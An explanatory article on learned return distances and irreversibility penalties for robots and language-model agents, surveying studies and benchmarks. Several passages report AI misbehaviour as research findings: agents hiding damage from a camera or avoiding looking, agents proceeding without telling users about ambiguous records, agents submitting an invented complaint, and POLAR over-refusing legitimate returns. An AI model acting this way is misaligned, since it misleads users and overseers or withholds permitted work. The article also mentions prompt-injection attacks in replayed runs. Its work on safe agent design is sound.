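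Overman and Bayati compared the method with attainable utility at a fixed weight in a grid world where animals are common in summer and rare in winter. In a 70-step summer run, the adaptive agent caused less harm than the fixed-weight agent (61 compared with 88). In winter it caused more (55 compared with 19) but visited nearly twice as many cells. Overman and Bayati consider this the right tradeoff, but it means the method keeps harm near a chosen rate even when the agent could easily cause less.

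Calibrating the penalty's weight can make up for poor scores, but only by penalizing some harmless actions more. If no action is more than B more useful than the baseline, and every harmful action has a penalty of at least κ before weighting, a weight of B/κ is enough to rule out all harmful actions. If learned distances give a permanent loss a penalty of 0.06 instead of 0.37, the required weight is about six times as high, and so is the weighted penalty on harmless actions that change the scores.

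The method also has to observe harm before it can adjust, and Overman and Bayati acknowledge that it is less suitable for very rare catastrophes. This is a serious limitation for irreversible actions. If the loss is 1 whenever the agent permanently breaks something, a target of 5% allows one breakage every 20 steps, and raising the weight afterwards doesn't repair the damage.

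## What goes wrong when the agent does not observe the full state?

So far, the distance network has mostly received the full state of the environment. A robot with a camera instead receives an *observation*, such as a picture of the room. An environment is *partially observable* when observations don't reveal the whole state, and two different states are *aliased* when they produce the same observation. A network trained on such observations can make a permanent loss look easy to undo. If the observations contain details that never repeat, the network can also make a harmless step look permanent.

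### Where the proof needs full states

Wang and colleagues attribute the triangle inequality to optimal behavior and the *Markov property*, which means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the agent's actions, not on how the agent got there. The Markov property matters because the proof joins two routes at an intermediate state. In Liu and colleagues' proof, for example, the agent follows the best policy for getting from x to y until it reaches y, then switches to the best policy for getting from y to z.

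This works only if the first leg ends where the second begins. A robot that relies on its camera may switch policies in a room that only looks like y, and the second policy then leads it somewhere else. Recent theory, such as Yamada and colleagues' work, still assumes that the agent observes the full state.

### A vase in the next room

A heavy robot takes one step down a hall, and the floor shakes enough to knock a vase off a shelf in the next room. When the robot steps back, its camera shows exactly what it showed before. The return distance of the first step is 1 if measured between observations but infinite if measured between full states, because the vase was whole before the step and is now in pieces.

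The network's distance is correct for the pictures, since one step brings the old picture back. More training wouldn't help, because the input doesn't contain the vase. A counterfactual baseline wouldn't help either. If the robot had stood still, its camera would show the same hall, so both inputs to the network would be identical and the penalty would be zero.

Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) treat this as a general problem in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*. They consider it inevitable that agents in complex settings will act on models that leave out parts of the environment.

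### Two rooms that look alike

Aliasing causes a further problem for networks that obey the triangle inequality. Suppose a hotel has two identical rooms, 50 steps apart. A spot x is one step from the first room, and a spot g is one step from the second. The only route from x to g passes through both rooms, so the true distance is 1 + 50 + 1 = 52 steps. The camera can't tell the rooms apart, so the recordings contain a single observation for both:

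| From | To | Fewest steps |
|---|---|---|
| x | a room | 1 |
| a room | g | 1 |
| x | g | 52 |

Since 52 is more than 1 + 1, these numbers violate the triangle inequality, and no quasimetric network can output all three. To output 52 for the whole trip, it would have to give at least one of the single steps a length of 26 or more, but QRL's limits hold each recorded step to its real length. The network therefore has to learn a distance of at most 2 from x to g, which implies a short cut that doesn't exist.

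Better optimization can't remove the shortcut. Steccanella and colleagues prove that the minimum action distance is the largest function that satisfies the one-step limits and the triangle inequality. If we apply the same reasoning to observations, the largest permitted distance is the length of the shortest path on a map that merges the two rooms, which is exactly 2. A recording of the full 52-step trip doesn't change this, because it only shows that the distance is at most 52.

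The merged room creates a false shortcut between the places around it. The learned distance from a place ten steps before the first room to a place ten steps beyond the second is 20 steps instead of 70. An ordinary network could store the distances 1, 1 and 52 without contradiction, but temporal-difference learning would still introduce some of the error, because it moves the estimate for x towards one plus the estimate for "a room".

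### A short cut that mends the vase

A false shortcut can also hide damage that the camera did record. Suppose the robot breaks the living-room vase in full view and then goes into the hall, which looks the same whether the vase is whole or broken. The recordings contain a step from the living room with shards to the hall. They also contain a step, recorded before the accident, from the hall to the living room with a whole vase. QRL then assigns a distance of at most two steps from the living room with shards to the living room with a whole vase.

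Wang and colleagues point out that a camera image contains only part of the true state, so outcomes look random and violate QRL's assumption of determinism. In this case, whether the robot finds a whole vase when it enters the living room looks like the toss of a coin. Methods that allow for chance do better, but they don't get the right answer either. Suppose γ is 0.99, half of the recorded moments in the hall come before the accident, and the robot always goes straight from the hall into the living room:

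| Method | Distance from shards to a whole vase, in steps |
|---|---|
| QRL | at most 2 |
| One-step consistency, as in Temporal Metric Distillation | about 4 |
| Contrastive learning with a quasimetric network | at most about 71 |
| True distance | ∞ |

The one-step rule treats the vase's condition as redrawn at random on each visit to the living room, as if the robot could leave and come back until it found the vase intact. Contrastive learning compares moments from entire trips, in which a broken vase never recovers, so its raw scores would be right. But the quasimetric network can't make the distance from a broken vase to an intact one longer than the one step to the hall plus the roughly 70 steps it gives for getting from the hall to an intact vase.

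### Pictures that never repeat

Adding detail to observations to fix aliasing can cause the opposite failure, in which reversible actions look permanent. If each picture includes a time stamp, no picture ever recurs, so even a walk down the hall looks permanent. The clock that Rahaman and colleagues added to the state causes the same problem. Observing the thickness of the robot's tires does too, because the tires wear down.

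Noise is less serious than a clock, because a noisy reading can recur. Suppose each picture contains a random number from 1 to 1,000, drawn again at every step. If the robot takes a step, returns and waits for the original number to reappear, it will need about 1,000 tries on average. With γ at 0.99, the successor distance is about 240 steps. The minimum action distance is still 1 because it doesn't depend on the odds, which is an advantage here.

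NoisyGridWorld, one of the test worlds Steccanella and colleagues built, works much like this. Each observation contains the agent's two coordinates and two random numbers, and the correct distance depends only on the coordinates. Their method, MadDist, was more accurate than its competitors there too.

If we stored the distances in a table, data like this would be useless, because each recording would be a chain of observations that appear only once, with no link back. A neural network can still use it because its encoder tends to give similar inputs similar codes, which in effect merges them. But this can also merge the two hotel rooms. The network has to ignore differences that don't matter and preserve those that do, and the recordings don't show which are which.

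### If every action is irreversible

A stronger objection is that the real world never returns to exactly the same state, whatever sensors the robot has. Every action, including doing nothing, releases heat and moves air molecules that nobody can put back. Small disturbances can also grow, as when someone takes a different route to work, meets different people and ends up having different children. In a complete description of such a world, every action has an infinite return distance, so a footstep gets the same score as a house fire.

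The usual reply is that an agent can preserve options even if it can't preserve states. A footstep permanently rearranges the air around a vase, but people can still have the vase whole. They lose that option if the vase breaks. Relative reachability and attainable utility can measure this difference if they use the right kind of goals.

This reply seems correct, but it depends heavily on the choice of goals. If a designer picked goals at random from a complete description of the world, nearly all of them would concern the positions of molecules. A robot that can't perceive molecules avoids this problem, because all those arrangements look the same to it. But it also can't perceive a poisonous gas, which people care about a lot.

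Ignoring effects that nobody could predict is also risky. The penalty would no longer include every distant consequence of a robot's footstep, but the agent would have a reason to cause harm in ways too complicated to predict.

### Tidying up for the camera

An agent that has to return to an earlier observation has an incentive to make things look as they did before instead of repairing them. Suppose mending a broken vase in the living room would take 200 steps, turning its broken side to the wall would take three, and closing the living-room door would take one. If the penalty is based on the difference between the view from the hall and the view at the start, closing the door removes it entirely, just as mending the vase would.

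If the penalty applies to each action separately, the agent may not need to close the door. Return distance measures how easily the agent *could* get the old view back, so breaking the vase already looks reversible if the agent could hide it afterward.

Penalties based on lost options can discourage an agent from looking. Suppose the vase has already fallen, but the robot hasn't seen the shards. While the robot is in the hall, the network still estimates a short distance from its current view to a view of the whole vase. When the robot opens the door, that distance jumps and the robot is penalized, even though opening the door did no damage. The robot can avoid the penalty by leaving the door shut.

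### What other people have learned

Suppose a robot displays a building's alarm code on its screen while a visitor watches, then clears the screen. Its sensor readings can all return to what they were, but the visitor still knows the code. The robot has no control over the visitor's memory, and since the visitor may have written the code down or told someone else, no observation could confirm that every copy is gone.

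The robot may not know whether there is anything to undo. If 20 people walked past the screen and each had an independent 10% chance of reading the code, there is an 88% chance that at least one of them knows it. Clearing the screen prevents further leaks but does not reduce that 88% chance.

Sometimes the robot can repair the consequences. Changing the alarm code takes a few steps and makes the old one useless, so the building can be secure again even though the old code is no longer secret. Someone's medical diagnosis can't be replaced in this way. Tong and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith whose title includes a name for this kind of problem, *Epistemic side effects*.

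### Distances learned from camera images

Despite these problems, distances learned from images can help an agent reach goals. Wang and colleagues found that QRL performed strongly on simulated robot-arm tasks with image observations, and they suggest it might work in other partially observable environments. These tasks are a fairly easy test of partial observability, because a still image of a robot arm hides its speed but probably not much else that matters.

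Buildings are harder because most of a building is out of view at any moment. In *VLD* (Visual Learned Distance), Milikic, Patel and Frey (2025) trained a network on about 3,000 hours of real and simulated video to estimate the number of steps between the current camera image and a picture of the goal. They measured how consistently the estimates decreased as a camera approached the goal, using a rank correlation that is 1 for a perfect order and 0 for a random one.

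In two collections of simulated buildings, the main version scored between 0.61 and 0.84, depending on the collection and the length of the trip. A version trained with QRL's objective scored between 0.06 and 0.20. Milikic and colleagues report that its estimates tended to saturate and to be too short for distant goals. False shortcuts between similar-looking places could explain the short estimates, but the researchers didn't test this. The QRL version also encoded the two images separately, while the main version compared them in detail, so this design difference may account for some of the gap in scores.

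The main version had trouble with anything out of sight. The researchers picked pairs of viewpoints from which the goal was invisible and checked whether the network could tell which was closer, where guessing would be right half the time:

| Position of the two viewpoints | Correct |
|---|---|
| One in the goal's room, one outside | 65% |
| Both in the goal's room | 59% |
| Both outside the goal's room | 53% |

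This is better than guessing, but a network that can barely identify the shorter of two hidden routes is unlikely to detect a broken vase in another room.

The robot also confused similar-looking places. When it navigated by the learned distances, it reached 58.7% of goals in one collection and 76.2% in the other. In 28% and 29% of the failures (about 12% and 7% of all attempts), it had not reached the goal but saw something deceptively similar to the goal picture, and could stop there. The navigating robot gained nothing from these confusions, but an agent penalized for failing to restore a view would have a reason to seek them out.

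These tests all measure the way forward to a goal, not the way back after an action, and mostly on walks that a person or robot could also make in reverse. The training also sets the distance between images from unrelated recordings to 100 steps, about 25 meters in the simulated buildings. That is also the longest distance it uses within a recording, so the network can't clearly distinguish an impossible return from a fairly long walk.

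An agent could have a high success rate even if its return distances were wrong. In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) described each goal to an agent by its exact distances from a set of landmarks in a maze, then corrupted those distances. In the worst case, nearby goals stayed in almost perfect order, but the rank correlation for distant goals fell from 1.00 to −0.41, so their order was partly reversed. The success rate fell by only 6.4 and 5.1 percentage points for the two learning algorithms they tried, and neither drop was statistically distinguishable from zero.

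The agent's own position mattered much more. When Sakib and colleagues encoded it so that nearby positions gave the network very different inputs, success in one large maze rose from 32% to 84%. The network already received the coordinates before this change, so a network can fail to use a difference between two states even when its observations contain it.

### Memory and beliefs

To make up for missing information, the agent could treat its complete history of observations and actions as the state. This would protect the triangle inequality, because two histories that lead to different predictions are never the same history. But a history can only grow, so the agent could never return to an earlier one, and every action would have an infinite return distance, as it does when the agent's observations include a clock.

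A short window of recent observations can repeat, but it leaves out everything earlier. When Milikic and colleagues gave their network five frames instead of one, its rank correlation rose by at most 0.02. Their frames are about 25 centimeters apart, so five frames cover only a meter of walking. A window could tell the hotel rooms apart only if it reached back to the last place where the two routes looked different, and it could keep track of a broken vase only if it covered as much time as the shards last.

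A *belief state* is more compact than a complete history and, unlike a history, can repeat. It assigns a probability to every possible state, given everything the agent has observed so far. For example, a robot that has counted its steps might be 99% sure which of two identical-looking hotel rooms it is in.

Measuring the distance back to an earlier belief would be a mistake because learning something is often irreversible. If the robot is 90% sure that the vase is whole and then looks, no ordinary action can make it 90% sure again. A penalty based on this distance would again discourage the robot from looking.

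It would be better to use the belief to average over return distances between full states. Suppose the robot takes a step, hears a crash next door and judges that there is a 30% chance that its step broke the vase. With each distance capped at 100, the score for the step is

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 100 = 30.7.

Looking into the living room afterwards gets a low score, because looking doesn't change the vase. This approach handles hidden damage and the incentive not to look, and it seems the most promising remedy in principle. But the robot needs a model that connects crashes with vases, and it can't form a belief about anything missing from that model. Wang and colleagues leave better support for partial observability to future work.

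### Choosing what has to match

A designer can also decide which features of a state the agent has to restore. Liu and colleagues define a goal as a feature that many states can share, such as a car's velocity. If outcomes are deterministic, the distance to such a goal is the distance to the closest state that has the feature. For a return distance, the features might include furniture positions and the condition of the vases, but not the time or camera noise. Walking down the hall and back then counts as fully reversible.

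The network should still take the full state as its starting point. If it uses the same features for starting points and goals, the hotel-room problem returns, because the "room" closest to x is the first one, but the "room" one step from g is the second. In the design by Liu and colleagues, the network that encodes the goal also receives the current state, so it can account for which matching state is closest from there.

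When transitions are random, the distance to the closest single state with a feature can overstate how hard the feature is to restore. Suppose one step takes the agent to one of 100 states with the feature, each with a probability of 1%. The agent is certain to restore the feature in that step, but it has only a 1% chance of reaching any particular one of those states.

Chosen features deal well with clocks and noise, but they don't reveal hidden damage. The robot still needs a way to find out about the vase in the next room, and the penalty doesn't cover anything the designer left off the list. Features can also miss differences that matter to people. A rule that checks shape and position would accept an identical replacement vase, even if the owner had inherited the original and wouldn't accept a substitute.

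### Full information during training

A simulator's state includes whether the vase in the next room is broken, even when the vase is out of the simulated camera's view. A designer can calculate the penalty from this full state during training, while the policy receives only camera images. The agent might learn to walk softly near shelves without seeing what falls off them. This works for damage that the simulator models and the policy can anticipate from its images.

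Training with exact distances and replacing them with learned ones later is riskier. Milikic and colleagues trained navigation policies in simulation on the true distance plus artificial errors. With generic random errors, the policies reached about 94% of goals in simulation, but only 4.9% and 11.5% when the image network supplied the distances. With errors that imitated the network's own, which depend on where the camera is pointing, the same change reduced success from 90.2% to 58.7% and from 92.2% to 76.2%. A physical robot using a policy trained with these imitated errors succeeded in 22 of 25 trials.

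A penalty used only during training avoids this switch, because the finished policy no longer uses the distance. The switch still happens with a threshold or a request for approval, because these require a score while the robot is working, when the simulator's information is no longer available.

### Learned abstractions

Finally, a network could learn which details to ignore. In *Dual Goal Representations*, Park, Mann and Levine (2025) describe a goal by the list of its distances from all other states. Two images of the same underlying state take equally long to reach, so they have the same list even if their noise differs. They prove that this list keeps enough information to reach the goal optimally. In practice, they approximate the list with a learned representation, which improved goal-reaching across 20 tasks, some with image inputs. They didn't test returning to an earlier state after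 an action.

The proof that the learned distances ignore observation noise assumes that each observation comes from only one underlying state. This rules out aliasing, where different states produce the same observation. The method can therefore merge two noisy pictures of the same room, but it can't separate two rooms that produce the same picture. It also keeps the time shown on a clock because, unlike noise, the time depends on what it was a step earlier and so belongs to the underlying state. The distances then reflect that 3:00 can't follow 3:01. Someone would still have to decide to exclude the time when measuring how hard an action is to undo.

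## Could a learned distance flag irreversible actions by language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses the actions, usually by calling *tools*, which are functions that read a file, book a flight or send a message. An action is one tool call with its arguments. The state covers everything the calls can change, including files, accounts, access rights and what other people have received. A return is a sequence of further calls that restores the features of the state the designer chooses. Those features can't include timestamps or activity logs.

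*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides an agent's state into two parts. The *epistemic state* is the text the model works from, and the program can always roll it back by cutting off the end. The *world state* is everything outside that text, and some changes to it are permanent. Only the world state matters for return distance. For example, resetting an agent's conversation after it pays an invoice doesn't return the money.

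*Can You Undo It?* sets three conditions for exact restoration. A complete record of the earlier state must exist, the agent must be able to write it back without anyone's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. If only the second condition fails, the distance back to the earlier state is infinite for the agent but may be short for an administrator.

### Deleting a file that has a backup

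Suppose an agent deletes a file that has an identical copy in a backup folder. One copy command restores it, so the return distance is 1. Without a backup, the distance is infinite. It is also infinite if the only backup is from yesterday and the goal is to recover the exact file, even if only a comma has changed since then.

Backups also expire. If the folder keeps copies for 30 days, the return distance jumps from 1 to infinity on the last day, and a score computed at the moment of deletion doesn't include this change. An inaction rollout would predict the loss, but discounting can make the penalty very small. With undiscounted reachability, the penalty for a loss n steps away is γ^n. If each step is an hour, n is 720, and the penalty is 0.0007 when γ is 0.99 and 0.93 when γ is 0.9999.

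Restoring the old version can do damage of its own. Experiments in *Can You Undo It?* tested this on four small text files that an agent had edited, sometimes with a later edit by someone else. All four files gave the same results:

| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole old file | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the file | Original file returns | Original file returns |
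| Someone edits another paragraph | Later edit is lost | Only the agent's edit disappears |
| Someone edits the same line | Later edit is lost | The merge stops and leaves the file alone |

Restoring the old file always brings back the state before the action, so by that measure the agent's edit is easy to undo in every row. In the second row, the merge gives a better result, the file as it would be now if the agent had never touched it. This is the inaction baseline, which seems to be the right one for shared files.

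The same call can also have very different return distances depending on details the agent may not see. When the experimenters closed and reopened a browser tab containing unsaved text, the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox restored text in a plain box, but Safari did not. All three lost text in a formatted editor.

### Sending an email

After sending an email, an agent can return its own mailbox to its earlier state in one step by deleting the message from its "sent" folder, but the recipient still has the message. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) and *Can You Undo It?* both classify emailing as irreversible. Zhai and colleagues classify it as compensable, because the sender can follow up with a correction.

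The disagreement is mostly about which state the agent has to restore. An agent that emails the wrong meeting time can fix the mistake with a second email, because the recipient only needs to know the right time. If it emails everyone's salaries, the recipient has to end up not knowing them, and no sequence of calls can do that. The same tool sends both emails, so a useful score has to depend on the content and the recipient. If a designer requires that recipients end up not knowing what they were sent, every email gets an infinite distance, and the flag amounts to a rule that the agent must ask before sending any email.

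Some mail programs hold outgoing messages for a few seconds, during which the return distance is 1. Zhai and colleagues argue that better tools can make actions easier to undo, for example by postponing irreversible steps or adding a way to compensate for them, but better planning can't do this once an action has been taken.

### Classes assigned in advance

Most systems in 2026 rely on people, often with a language model's help, to judge reversibility tool by tool. Zhai and colleagues use four classes:

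- *Idempotent* actions, such as reading a file, leave the world as it is and cost nothing to undo.
- *Reversible* actions, such as creating a file, have an exact inverse.
- *Compensable* actions, such as booking a ticket, have no exact inverse, but a further action can make the result acceptable at some cost.
- *Irreversible* actions, such as a settled payment, have no remedy or only a prohibitively expensive one.

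They use the classes to decide how far an agent should backtrack when a user changes their mind halfway through a task. Their rule goes back to just before the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request. They compared several methods over a total of 1,008 runs, in which an agent using DeepSeek-V3 planned events, arranged travel or published reports with simulated tools. A language model graded the results from 1 to 5. The rule scored 3.07 and threw away 0.78 completed actions per run, while starting from scratch scored 3.17 and threw away 11.41. The rule used more tokens, about 137,000 per run compared with 117,000. Since the simulated tools came with their classes attached, the experiment measures how useful correct labels are but doesn't test how often real labels would be correct.

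*Can You Undo It?* labels real tools, 536 of them on 20 servers:

| Class | Meaning | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | 333 |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state | 31 |
| R2 | A known action compensates at a limited cost | 18 |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person or unlimited effort | 39 |
| R4 | Irreversible | 115 |

Rules can change a tool's class depending on its arguments, and a tool nobody has labeled counts as R4. The labels are drafts. One of the paper's two authors rated 148 of the tools again, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions. Only 75 of the new ratings matched the draft labels, and 67 were more severe. Some of the differences depended on who would do the recovering and whether outsiders might have seen the change.

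The paper also replays 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to count how often different rules would have required approval. In some runs, an attacker had planted instructions in material the agent read. The harmful action could be identified in 29 of the successful attacks.

| When to ask | Harmful actions caught, of 29 | Questions in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
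| Before any action that writes | 18 | 1,895 |
| By class, with web visits as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |
| By class, with extra checks on web visits and outgoing data | 29 | 1,904 |

The improvement from 18 to 29 comes entirely from treating a web visit as a possible data leak. Without that, the five classes do almost as well as asking before every write. A finer measure of reversibility, learned or not, would have to beat that simple rule to be worth using.

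### A map of ways back

POLAR looks for an actual way back before the agent acts. A person first writes a map of how the tools relate to each other, and the program searches it for a sequence that would undo the proposed call. Each step gets a score between 0 and 1, where w is the map-maker's confidence in the entry:

| Relation | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Another tool is the exact inverse | None in the airline map | w |
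| The same tool undoes itself under some condition | Changing the bags on a reservation | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another call compensates, with some loss | Changing flights and paying the fare difference | w × (1 − loss) |
| The call uses up something irreplaceable | Spending a single-use certificate | 0 |
| The call reaches someone outside | Emailing a certificate | 0 |

A sequence scores as much as its weakest step. If no sequence scores at least 0.80, POLAR refuses the call.

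This is a reachability measure with costs set by hand. It differs from R in how it combines steps. With R, reachabilities multiply along a route, so each extra step makes the return look harder. POLAR multiplies only within a single compensating step. Ten steps that each score 0.81 still score 0.81 together and pass, whereas their product is 0.12. If we define a distance as −log(score), POLAR's rule gives

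d(x, z) ≤ max(d(x, y), d(y, z)),

which is stricter than the triangle inequality. The distance measures the worst step of the return and ignores its length. The search also stays on paper, because POLAR neither tries the return nor predicts the full state that the action would produce.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, with six models in three domains and 150 runs for each combination. Average task reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose in 8 of the 18 model-domain combinations. In the airline domain, the four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18, while the two strongest lost 0.07 and 0.12. In retail, five of the six models did worse, and gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR often refused to return or exchange delivered goods, which customers legitimately ask for.

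Even the airline gains may not come mainly from the map. Kang and colleagues reran the test with only the exact-inverse relation. The airline map contains no exact inverses, so this version refused nearly every change. It gained 0.087 over its baseline, compared with 0.080 for the full map. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show a benefit beyond refusing more often, and that task reward doesn't measure how much harm POLAR prevented.

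### Asking a model for one word

The simplest alternative is to ask a language model whether an action is reversible. Kang and colleagues provide a prompt that describes a tool call and requests one word, "REVERSIBLE" or "IRREVERSIBLE", and any other answer blocks the call. They report no results for this prompt. Their main comparison is with a more elaborate critic that queries GPT-4o-mini twice per call and includes the conversation so far. POLAR earned more reward than this critic with all six models in the airline domain, but the critic did better in 10 of the other 12 combinations of model and domain.

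Evidence from robotics is discouraging for quick verdicts. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) used a simulator to determine whether a robot could recover from each state. The vision-language model Qwen2-VL was almost useless at predicting this when simply asked. A small classifier trained on a vision model's internal features was accurate, so the features contained the relevant information, but such classifiers did not transfer to different kinds of manipulation task. Qwen2-VL is an old model, and current ones may do much better, especially with software, where they can read the documentation.

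### What would learning the costs add?

A learned distance could find ways back to an earlier state that nobody had thought to map, by joining steps from separate recordings. It could also reflect conditions that a label leaves out. For example, the label in *Can You Undo It?* for saving a commit in Git, a version-control program, relies on a standard command to restore the earlier state. In the paper's tests, the command worked for an ordinary commit but failed in two other situations. If the user was partway through merging two versions, it lost Git's record of the merge. If someone else had made a later commit, it undid that one instead of the agent's. A network trained on enough examples of all three situations could learn to tell them apart.

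Those examples have to include attempts to go back, and a sandbox that can be reset is a good place to collect them:

1. Save a snapshot of the sandbox.
2. Take an action.
3. Let an agent try to undo it with its ordinary tools.
4. Compare the result with the snapshot, reload the snapshot and repeat.

The reload must stay out of the recordings. Otherwise, the network would learn that everything is one step from being undone.

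Suitable sandboxes already exist. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) automatically generated 42 of them in *AGENTABSTAIN*, with 541 tools, 176 of which change the sandbox's state. Suppose we test each of these 176 tools from 100 starting states. If an attempt to return to the starting state works one time in 20, we need 59 attempts per case for a 95% chance of seeing one work. That is about a million attempts in total, which seems feasible for small simulated services.

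But sandboxes contain no real people. A simulated recipient's inbox may be a row in a database, and if the agent has a tool that deletes the row, the network will learn that sending an email is easy to undo. The designer could prevent this by giving each simulated recipient a memory that no tool can erase. What the network then learned about email would come from that design decision, much as POLAR's zero for emailing comes from its map.

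Real services don't let an agent make thousands of attempts to learn how hard an action is to undo. An airline won't let it book and cancel the same seat repeatedly, and customers can't forget a message so that the agent can send it again. Ordinary logs don't supply the missing data, because they contain few returns to an earlier state. Hand-set penalties therefore look hard to replace for actions that affect the outside world.

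### The nearest learned distances

The closest learned counterparts come from robotics and visual navigation. They use a *latent world model*, a network that compresses camera images and predicts how an action changes the compressed version. In August 2026, Sommer and Schilling added a metric residual network that estimates the number of steps from a predicted state to a goal.

In a simulated world with two rooms and one doorway, a standard planner reached 73.0% of goals 100 steps away when it used the learned distance, compared with 13.3% when it used straight-line distance between compressed images. With a two-jointed arm and a tight target, the same planner did worse with the learned distance (63.3% compared with 80.3%). None of the tasks tested irreversibility.

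Sommer and Schilling's world model sometimes predicted that a robot had gripped a cube when it had missed. Retraining on failed attempts reduced the problem but didn't remove it. A system that predicted the results of software commands could similarly predict that a restore had worked when it hadn't, and that error would matter a great deal for return distances.

Two other papers describe similar methods. *Directed Temporal Representations for Offline Visual Control* (2026) fits a metric residual distance to the fixed features of an existing world model. *Progress-JEPA* (2026) trains one on step counts from expert demonstrations, always measured from an earlier moment to a later one. The training includes no step counts for the reverse direction, so using the model's output as a return distance would be risky.

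Work on web and software agents seems to use simpler measures, and no published study appears to train a quasimetric for them. *WebOperator* (2025) checks the type of request a browser sends. If that type usually changes data on the server, the program treats the action as irreversible and stops its search from backtracking past it. *Task-State Governance* (2026) sorts actions into reversible, compensatable and irreversible, and its undo window marks the effects that a rollback can't reverse.

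*Action Conditioned Bisimulation For GUI Agent Memory* (2026) comes closest to a return distance. It builds a graph of the screens an agent has visited and labels each recorded step 0 if some recorded route leads back and 1 if none does. Counting the steps on the shortest route back would give the distance that QRL aims for, without a neural network. This distance would make the same mistakes as QRL when the recordings contain no return route or when two different situations produce the same screen.

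### When agents know they can undo it

A score may also change how an agent behaves. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents requests such as cancelling a customer's flight reservation. The search results showed one matching reservation but gave the total as two. A careful agent would look up the other one or ask. When the tool marked the cancellation as permanent, 36 earlier models went ahead in 54% of runs. When the search results listed both reservations, they went ahead in 20%.

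Zhao and colleagues then told 13 of these models that the action could be undone and gave them a tool for restoring the record. Models that had held back before now acted more often. This would have been reasonable if they had told the user about the second reservation, because the user could then have objected in time. But of the 12 models that acted when the search only counted the second record, 11 mentioned it in at most half of those runs. The newest models in the study, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 astra, never acted on the reported count when the action was permanent, but they didn't take the undo test.

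A short return distance is little help to a user who doesn't know that anything needs undoing. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and zip code to a simulated shop. When the search returned the wrong customer first, agents changed that customer's account in about a quarter of conversations, mostly without questioning whose it was. Someone could reverse many of these changes in a few steps, so a flag based on return distance might miss them. It would be safer to report every change to the user, and perhaps not to show the agent its own score.

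A flag would be more useful for a failure that Liu and colleagues observed in the AgentAbstain tests. When asked to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one, agents cancelled first and then found that no suitable seat was available. A large return distance on the cancellation could prompt the agent to check for seats first. The tests paired a version of each task in which the agent should act with one in which it should hold back, and the best of 17 models handled only 59.5% of these paired tasks correctly.

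### A form on someone else's website

Suppose an agent is testing whether a public website works and submits an invented complaint through the contact form. A member of staff starts to investigate, and the agent cannot withdraw the form.

The request-type rule in *WebOperator* would probably catch this, since submitting a form usually sends data to the server. The classes in *Can You Undo It?* would probably catch it too, since they put deliberate delivery to outsiders in R4. A learned distance would catch it only if the training data represented the staff properly. In a sandbox where the agent could delete its own submission, the network would learn a return distance of 1 and fail to flag the complaint.

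Even an exact return distance would be the same for a false complaint and a true one, because the agent can't take back either. The flag could hold the form for a person to review, but the reviewer would still have to notice that the complaint was invented. If the agent submits hundreds of honest forms a day, the reviewer will see hundreds of identical warnings.
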